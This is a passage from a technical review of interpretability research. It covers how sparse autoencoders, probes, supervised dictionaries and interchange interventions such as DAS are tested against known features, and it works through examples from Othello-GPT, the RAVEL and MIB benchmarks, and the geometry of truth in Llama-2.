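In other words, a mixture of the latents should produce the same mixture of the outputs. With this term, clamping the adjective latent shifted the generated parts of speech as predicted, so the intervention can work in this model. But the method found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors don't depend on the rest of the sentence, and it found none in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. Also, when the clamping was strong, far fewer of the generated sentences were grammatical.

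Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar differently in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They therefore knew which concepts were in the text but not which features the models used. They could also control how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the data for the SAEs.

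The SAEs separated the concepts well when judged by correlation. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Mueller and colleagues then steered with the best latent for each concept and measured its selectivity, which is the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on all the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 comparisons and 0.62 in the other. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, though each side effect may be smaller than the intended one. Raising the correlation between concepts from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause of the low selectivity.

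The effect of steering with two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This shows that the latents don't interfere with each other, but it doesn't show isolation, because each can still change several concepts. The size of this problem is uncertain because Mueller and colleagues set each latent to five times its highest normal value, which could produce off-distribution activations, and measured the effects with probes on the last layer instead of in generated text.

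### Supervised dictionaries for a real task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, looked for known features in GPT-2 small, a language model that was not trained for this purpose. They used indirect object identification, a task that earlier researchers had studied closely in the same model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The earlier researchers had found that the model detects the repeated name and its position, excludes that name, and copies the other one. Three attributes therefore describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

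The method starts by computing one vector for each value of each attribute. For "the indirect object is Mary", this is the average activation over prompts with that property minus the average over all prompts:

u(Mary) = E[a | indirect object = Mary] − E[a]

The overall average plus the three vectors that apply to a prompt should then approximate its activation. In the toy review network, the overall average is (0, 0), the vector for praise is (3, 4) and the vector for French is (4, −3). Their sum is (7, 1), exactly the activation for French praise.

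Three tests check whether this supervised dictionary deserves to serve as a benchmark. The sufficiency test replaces the real activations with the approximations and checks that the model still prefers the right name. The necessity test does the reverse, keeping only the overall average and whatever the approximation missed, and checks that the preference disappears. The control test is a flip test. To change Mary to Mike, the experimenter computes

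a − u(Mary) + u(Mike)

and runs the rest of the model. An edit counts as accurate if the next token is the same as when the experimenter patches in activations from a prompt that really contains Mike instead of Mary. This comparison is useful because it does not require the experimenter to guess how the model should react. The supervised dictionary passed all three tests.

SAEs are harder to score because their latents have no labels, and several latents may together represent one attribute. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a search procedure to find which latents to remove and add to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the activation from the changed prompt. In the main comparison, the search could change only two latents, the same number of vectors as a supervised edit changes. One version could use any active latents, and another was limited to those that best matched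 the attribute being edited.

Because of this freedom, an SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order, like Dictionary B in the toy network, could pass by exchanging a single latent, which would overwrite everything at once. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues also recorded how much of the activation each edit removed.

Standard SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did well on sufficiency and necessity but were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Two newer types, gated and especially TopK SAEs, came close to the dictionary, particularly when the search could use any latents. An SAE with random, untrained decoder directions did much worse, so the search procedure alone doesn't explain the good results. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task, so the good results apply to SAEs that had seen only this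 kind of sentence. The TopK SAE also used exactly three latents per activation, one for each attribute.

The supervised dictionary's features are also less certain than a compiled program's. Makelov and colleagues chose the attributes, and another choice might describe the model equally well. The evidence that the model uses the chosen attributes comes from earlier interventions and from the dictionary's own results. The dictionary is therefore a fair standard for judging SAEs, but a weak one for deciding whether interventions can be trusted.

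Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) designed *SAGE* to avoid the months of earlier work that such a benchmark needs. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and uses gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference in output. It then confirms the most promising locations by ablation and builds the supervised vectors there. On the indirect object task, these vectors scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity, and over 90 percent of edits succeeded. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had to continue a repeated pattern, the scores stayed above 0.9 and more than 80 percent of edits succeeded. With publicly available SAEs on Gemma, the success rate was 40 to 50 percent, even with 16 edits per prompt. Both tasks use rigid sentence templates, and the gradient estimates can miss relevant locations.

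### Language models that follow a known rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy learned its own randomly chosen decision tree, which used one to four of the fields, so the researchers knew which fields should determine its decisions. They kept only models that followed their tree at least 95 percent of the time.

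A third of the models also learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation. This controls for a common problem where an interpretability tool can seem to succeed even though asking the model would have worked as well.

Another language model then received ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored how well its proposed rule predicted decisions on new inputs. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with margins of error of about two points.

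| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were true but was misleading when they were false. Only the gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each field affects the decision, helped consistently. This may be because the scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, whereas the scores from several other tools depended mostly on which field it was. The SAE scores contained almost no information about the rule.

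This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model rather than the finetuned ones, and accuracy also depends on how well the second model interprets what it receives. More importantly for causal tests, Zhong and colleagues know which fields determine the output but not how the model represents them, and they do not claim that the model contains an explicit tree. Experimenters can therefore use Pando to check whether a model relies on a certain field, but it does not give them a true direction to compare with a candidate.

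### Certainty against realism

The more an experimenter controls the inside of a network, the less it resembles a model that anyone would want to interpret. This affects how to read a surprising result. Suppose that a flip test finds no effect for a feature that is supposed to be true:

| Test model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Toy model, after checking that W contains the feature | The test is faulty |
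| Tracr program | The test is faulty |
| InterpBench network | The test is faulty, or training did not fully impose the program |
| Network trained on designed data or a grammar | The network solves the task another way, or represents the property elsewhere |
| Supervised dictionary | The vector is incomplete, or the test is faulty |
| Pando model | The direction is wrong, since only the deciding fields are known |

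A sensible order is to start at the top, where an error in the test is easiest to recognise, and move down once the test gives the right answers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like Zhong and colleagues, defend simplified benchmarks by arguing that a method that fails in easy conditions is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is reasonable if the simplified model is easier in every relevant respect. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so a synthetic dataset could be harder in some way. Success is even less informative than failure, because a test that works on separate, hand-placed variables may never have been tried on a model with superposition or backup copies of a feature.

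A network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves is an unusually good compromise, because ordinary training set its weights but the rules determine the board position after every move.

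## A flip test step by step in a model that plays Othello

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs lie in the centre at the start, and black moves first. A player must place a disc that traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't make such a move misses the turn.

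Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, such as C5. The model has eight layers, and its activations have 512 entries.

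On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

Random play makes the model's output easy to check. Every legal move is equally likely, so a perfect model would divide its probability evenly among the legal moves and give the others none. The legal moves depend on the state of the board, which suggests that the model represents that state. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, black or white, so there are 64 × 3 = 192 candidate features.

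### Flipping one square

Li and colleagues first needed a way to read the board off the activations. Linear probes did badly. They misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, only a few points better than probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of their own got as few as 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent on the random network. Li and colleagues used these nonlinear probes for the flip test, which has five steps:

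1. Choose a partial game and one disc to flip. Call the board after the flip B′.
2. Run the model on the game as far as the fourth layer, and take the activation x at the latest move.
3. Compute the probe's loss L, which measures how far its reading p(x) is from B′. Change the activation slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where α sets the size of the change. Repeat until the probe reports the new colour.
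4. Run the next layer. It may partly restore the old colour, because it also receives information from earlier moves, which the edit left alone. Make the same edit again there, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Take the model's N most likely next moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and compare them with those legal moves.

This example uses one corner of a board and ignores lines that run outside it. B4 and B5 are white, C4 is black, the other squares are empty, and black is to move. The experimenter flips B4 to black.

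| Move | Original board | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| A4 | Legal (traps B4 against C4) | Illegal |
| A6 | Legal (traps B5 against C4) | Legal |
| B6 | Illegal | Legal (traps B5 against B4) |

Here N is 2, and a successful edit makes A6 and B6 the two most likely moves. If the edit had no effect, the model's top two moves would still be A4 and A6, which counts as two errors, one for including A4 and one for leaving out B6. The score also partly checks isolation, since A6 has to stay in the top two. But it would not show whether the edit accidentally changed a second disc without affecting the legal moves.

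Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases on boards that can occur in a legal game. The edited model made an average of 0.12 errors per case. Without an edit, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the altered boards. Each illegal move on the model's list replaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so 0.12 errors per case is about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without an edit. These cases address the objection that, on a reachable board, the edited activation might resemble one from another game, so the model could respond as it had learned to respond to that game. No such game exists for an unreachable board. The edits may have produced off-distribution activations, but disruption alone seems unlikely to produce the right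 list of moves so consistently.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different worry, that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board instead of the model. The flips largely rule this out, because an edit that fooled only the probe would not have changed the model's moves to match the edited board. They don't show how the model stores the board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

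Li and colleagues concluded from the poor linear probes that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The same model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white.

To see why this defeats a linear probe for colour, let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

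c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If a black disc stays where it is, c remains 1, but m changes sign whenever the turn passes to the other player. No weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if the activation contains both values. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself.

The table shows the best accuracy at any layer for each kind of probe, and the average number of errors after a flip.

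| Probe | Accuracy | Errors after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty, linear | 75.0% | Not included in the comparison |
| Black, white or empty, nonlinear | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Mine, yours or empty, linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |
| No edit | – | 2.72 |

About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed every colour would also score about 75 percent. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compares probe scores with a floor, the score that simple information about the input allows. For Othello, the floor comes from a board on which discs never flip. The linear black-and-white probe scores below this floor, while the linear mine-and-yours probe achieves 92 percent of the possible improvement over it.

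The new coding also made the flip much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, instead of repeatedly adjusting the activation with a nonlinear probe. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per case, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

The rules of Othello determine the whole board after every move, but a network could represent that board with different variables. It could code each disc as black or white, or as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. Both codings describe the board completely, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, but only the second gives each square state a fixed direction in this model. Suppose an experimenter had taken "B4 is black" as a known feature and tested the model's "mine" direction for B4 as a candidate. Adding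 that direction would make the disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns. The test would fail half the time, and the experimenter might reject a direction that the model uses on every turn. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

The list of 192 square states was also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, information that isn't needed to describe the current board. They subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, then compared the model's moves with the legal moves on a board altered to match. The edit reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore appears to use the feature, although less cleanly than it uses "mine" and "yours".

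A successful flip does not identify the exact direction either. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. They trained a separate linear probe for each game, and the matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. But the directions from ordinary Othello changed the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own directions. Chawla and colleagues see this as evidence that the games share a representation. It also means that a direction noticeably different from the best one could pass the flip test, perhaps because they pushed at all eight layers and had not fully tuned the strength.

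### Boards that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

The choice of layer to edit matters as well as the choice of direction. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time. They took two possible next moves, A and B, and changed the activation after B so that a linear probe decoded the board that would follow A. They then checked whether the model's outputs came to resemble its outputs after A.

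The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, probably because the model has already used the board by then, even though linear probes there identified "mine", "yours" and "empty" with 99.5 percent accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues found a similar gap in models with only one layer. The smallest of these predicted a legal move about 95 percent of the time, and probes could read much of the board from its activations, but editing the board in those activations did not change its moves as expected. They averaged these results over only 50 games, so the exact boundary between layers is uncertain.

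Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit several layers to change the model's predictions. One explanation is that later layers still receive the original board from earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers gradually write the board while others already use it. Editing one layer may therefore fail to change the predictions even if the board can be read from that layer. An experimenter who edited only a single late layer would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the board.

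From about the thirtieth move, the model often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it has the complete board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the moves. The flip test still worked in 1,000 cases from this half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. If so, a successful flip shows that the board affects the output, but not that the model uses only the board.

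### Sparse autoencoders and the board

Once researchers had the "mine" and "yours" directions, they could test whether an SAE would find them without labels. An early attempt in 2024 used a less-trained copy of Othello-GPT that predicted illegal moves about 5 percent of the time. Linear probes detected 180 of the 192 square states well, meaning that they scored a random board with the state higher than a random board without it more than 90 percent of the time. Only 9 of the SAE's 1,024 latents met this standard for any square state, and all 9 detected empty squares. Using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder raised the total to 33.

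Some other latents had a clear meaning that was not on the list. One fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. We would expect this if an SAE tends to learn one latent for a common pattern rather than several for its parts, as in Dictionary B. Individual squares may also be the wrong features to look for in later layers, where the model mainly has to compute which moves are legal. The result of 9 out of 180 therefore shows that the SAE missed features that affect the model's moves, but not that the latents it found were meaningless.

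*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* contrasts this search for one latent per square state with the more flexible question of whether the latents together represent the state of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same design. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 percent of the time.

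Their first score, coverage, finds the best single latent for each property g in a set G, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averages the results:

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, g).

A latent counts as active when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The second score, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents that correctly indicate some property at least 95 percent of the time when active. It then uses whichever of these latents are active to fill in the boards of another 1,000 games, and computes F1 for the result. The table gives the best scores.

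| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The low scores on random weights show that the SAEs found something the models had learned, and the gap between coverage and reconstruction shows how the SAEs represented it. Suppose one latent fires when B4 and C4 are both mine, and another when B4 is mine and C4 is not. B4 is mine whenever either latent fires, so together they reconstruct that square perfectly. But if each fires in half the cases where B4 is mine, each has an F1 of only about 0.67 for B4. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction without having a latent for any individual square.

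The Othello coverage score may be too low, however. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out that Karvonen's evaluation code divides by all 192 square states but scores only the 128 that are not empty, so an SAE cannot get more than 0.667. If this affected the published 0.52, the corrected score would be 0.78, which is much better but still well below the probe's.

Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved the coverage and reconstruction scores, while the usual measures of sparsity and of damage to the model's predictions showed no benefit. But coverage and reconstruction are both correlational.

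In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar compared edits made with linear probes to edits based on SAE latents in a chess model. They judged success by the probability that the edited model gave to legal moves. The linear probe edits succeeded 88 percent of the time, and the SAE edits only 41 percent. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that the strength of an edit in chess must shrink exponentially as the game gets longer to keep the model's outputs valid. A comparison between two methods is therefore fair only if each is used at a suitable strength.

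*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that in Othello-GPT, SAEs separate the parts of combined features more robustly than linear probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification. That could be true of patterns nobody thought to label. But for the squares themselves, the evidence for the probe directions is stronger because they have passed the flip test.

### Neurons that follow rules

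The model also has to turn its representation of the board into a list of legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for neurons that carry out parts of this step. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move, and the discs that had just flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row, so that it gives a readable rule. For example, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine, which is a pattern that makes the empty square a legal move.

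In layer 5, such trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. This evidence is correlational, so Singh and colleagues also ablated the neurons. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines of discs that could make a move there legal. They set the neurons for the first line to zero and measured how much the move's probability fell in positions where only the first line made it legal. As a control, they did the same in positions where only the second line made it legal. If the rules are right, the ablation should lower the move's probability much more in the first group.

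| Effect of the ablation | Chosen line | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, without the 12 squares nearest the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value, without those 12 squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |

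The difference is in the predicted direction and large for the more extreme effects. But even away from the centre, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, and ablation also had some effect on the control line. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons do what their rules describe but that the model has other mechanisms too. This evidence is weaker than that for the board directions, because a flip changes the list of legal moves almost perfectly, whereas these ablations usually only make one legal move less likely.

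### Illegal moves

Cao and colleagues studied the rules for changing the board rather than its state. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move legal only for the other player. When they let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, 885 contained no illegal moves.

They then inserted illegal moves into real games and trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5. Given one legal and one illegal move, the first probe gave the illegal move a higher "illegal" score about 94 percent of the time. A second probe classified each move as legal or as breaking one of the three rules, and it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

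Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labels. They measured the distance between the activations for consecutive moves and compared it with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. The distance tended to be shorter for illegal moves. When they compared a legal move with an illegal one, as before, this measure ranked the pair correctly 68 percent of the time. Computing the distance from SAE latents raised this to about 75 percent for the best of eight types of SAE.

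All of this evidence is correlational too. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test to future work and suggest pushing activations towards each kind of violation. It may be difficult to decide what the model should do next, because the rules of Othello don't define how a game should continue after an illegal move. The original test was so convincing because the rules determine every legal move after an experimenter flips a disc, and this test would lack such a list of correct answers.

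Cao and colleagues also describe earlier work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It could accept a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. A model can therefore predict legal moves well on ordinary games and still rely on the particular sequence as well as the board. An experimenter can check for this without any intervention by comparing the model's predictions after different sequences that lead to the same board.

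### Why few tasks allow such a test

Othello has three useful properties that rarely occur together. A short program can compute the board after any sequence of moves, so exact labels for the probes are easy to get. The experimenter can change one square and leave the other 63 alone. The rules also determine the correct output for any altered board, including boards that no game can reach.

Random play helps too, because the model then has to predict only which moves are legal. In human chess games, players choose among legal moves for strategic reasons. If an experimenter turns a knight into a bishop inside the model, the rules still determine which moves are legal, but not which of them the model should now prefer. Karvonen and colleagues included strategic properties, such as pins (pieces that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one), which they had to choose themselves.

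Ordinary text lacks all three advantages. No program can list everything a paragraph implies about its characters, and changing one fact usually changes others. If a character turns out to be lying, that affects what she knows, what she wants and what other people will say to her. Nobody can list every acceptable next word for the altered story. Some narrow tasks come closer, such as tracking the values of variables in a computer program, where running the changed program gives the right answer. For most concepts in a language model, the experimenter has to find a small part of the output where changing the feature should have a clear effect, and separately choose which other behaviour should stay the same.

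## Flip tests for concepts in language models

Ordinary text has no rules for computing the right output after a flip, but an experimenter can often get it from a second input, using an interchange intervention. For example, the experimenter takes the value of a "country" feature from a prompt about Tokyo (the source) and inserts it into a prompt about Paris (the base). The model should then place Paris in Japan.

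### Paired inputs

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal S, keeps the third number separately, and then adds the two. It also says where the network stores S, for example in a hidden unit L. The test has five steps:

1. Work through the hypothesised algorithm for the base input [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the output is 9.
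2. Do the same for the source input [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the base, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and record the value of L.
5. Run the network on the base, replace L with the recorded value, and see whether the output is 14.

A wrong answer can also be informative. An output of 9 would suggest that the network ignores L, and 15 would suggest that L contains all three numbers. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, since L could hold the first number alone (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 5 + 6). The test can't show that the network uses L if S is the same for both inputs. With the source [2, 2, 6], for example, S is 4 for both, so the prediction is 9 and even an unused unit would pass.

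Experimenters therefore use many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [Network(b, L ← s) = Algorithm(b, S ← s)]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s. The arrow means "takes its value from", and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this measure. Under this theory, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects, and IIA measures how closely they match. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA if it solves the task with a different algorithm. How good an IIA of 0.8 is depends on how many of the chosen pairs an unused unit would pass.

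### Learning which directions to swap

The hypothesis has to name a place in the network, and single neurons are often the wrong place. In the toy review network, swapping neuron 1 flipped both outputs, whereas swapping the praise value flipped only the verdict. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such a direction, or a subspace of several directions, from the pairs themselves. The swap is

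h′ = h_b + WᵀW(h_s − h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. The rows of W are k directions of length one, at right angles to each other, and WᵀW keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace they span. Training starts with random directions. For each pair, it makes the swap, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts W to reduce the error, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter chooses k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, describes a version that learns the size of the subspace as well.

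Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. DAS found subspaces for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" with an IIA of up to 1.00, while no group of neurons they tried scored above 0.73.

They then tested BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word implies the second", again with an IIA of 1.00. But this subspace split almost perfectly into smaller ones that identify the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test succeeded even though the subspace stored only the words. A similar attempt to split the "left pair matches" subspace failed, which suggests that the first network does store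 the match itself. Because DAS searches so many directions, it can also raise IIA above chance in very wide networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a dataset for testing whether a swap changes one attribute of an entity and leaves its others unchanged. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers tested Llama2-7B on entities and prompts it handled well, so its accuracy on cities was about 97 percent before any swap.

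For the continent, the base might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter swaps the candidate feature at the last token of the city's name, and the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. The source sentence doesn't ask about continents, so the swap is less likely to copy an answer the model has already computed.

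Two scores measure these requirements for an attribute A and a candidate F:

Cause(A) = share of prompts about A where swapping F changes the answer to the source's value

Iso(A) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{B ≠ A} (share of prompts about B where swapping F leaves the base's value)

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Here n is the number of attributes, and Iso stands for isolation. A swap that does nothing gets a cause score near 0 percent and an isolation score near 100 percent, so its combined score is close to 50 percent. That is the baseline for the results below, which are for entities that the methods had not seen in training.

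| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Combined score, all entity types | Country: cause | Country: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5 | – | – |
| PCA | Directions along which activations vary most, selected with a probe | 39.5 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| SAE | Latents selected with a probe | 48.6 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal defeats a linear probe | 48.8 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
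| Neuron mask | Neurons selected by training on swaps | 52.2 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| DAS | A subspace learned from swaps | 56.5 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with isolation added to the training goal | 60.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

By cause score alone, ordinary DAS was the best method for the country, but swapping its subspace disturbed the answer about another attribute roughly 70 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS mostly fixed this, but its cause score was 18 points lower.

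The SAE's combined score is about the same as the score for doing nothing. Its candidate for a city's language had almost no causal effect, with a cause score of 5 percent and an isolation score of 92 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because Huang and colleagues trained theirs on only 100,000 sentences for each entity type, and any error in reconstructing the activation also affects the swap. But even multi-task DAS scores only about ten points higher than doing nothing. Its cause score for verbs was 9 percent, so what it learned about the past tense of some verbs, for example, hardly carried over to others.

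The result also depends on the layer. Multi-task DAS found a subspace that often changed the country from layer 8 onwards, but isolation rose from about 50 percent at layer 8 to 80 percent at layer 16. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 might have concluded that the model doesn't represent the country separately.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with all five methods that used labels, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be impossible if the model itself does not represent two attributes separately. A low score can therefore be a correct finding about the model.

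### Newer models and harder variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of RAVEL in a broader benchmark with newer models. Another MIB task shows how to choose pairs that separate two hypotheses. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and it might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up the letter there. Suppose the base has choices A to D and the source has its correct answer in second place, labelled Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output B, while swapping in its finished answer should make the model output Q.

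Another task tests whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base is 17 + 25 = 42, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's "carry" variable with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives average IIA, in percent, across layers in Llama-3.1 8B. The middle two methods learn a mask that selects which neurons or latents to swap.

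| Method | Answer position | Carry | City's country | City's continent | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 54 | 58 | 75 | 63 |
| Neurons | 66 | 47 | 53 | 68 | 58 |
| SAE latents | 58 | 38 | 50 | 64 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 35 | 47 | 53 | 47 |

DAS's lead is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. It is more surprising that publicly available SAEs gave worse units than the model's own neurons. On the city tasks, half the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so an intervention without any effect would again score about 50. The SAE latents for "country" did no better than this on average, although the best layer reached 57.

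Every method did poorly on the carry variable, and in Gemma-2 the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on this benchmark, methods that used nonlinear transformations improved substantially on the earlier results for locating variables. That makes the second explanation more plausible in general, but nonlinear methods can also more easily find something that passes the test by accident.

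### Flipping true and false

A statement's truth has only two possible values, unlike a city's country, so steering along one direction might be enough to flip it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried this with Llama-2 models, using prompts that contain two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada."

Marks and Tegmark looked for where to intervene by copying activations, one position and layer at a time, from a prompt containing "Toronto" into the same prompt with "Chicago". The model's answer changed when they copied activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. They therefore looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement, over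 its last word and the full stop.

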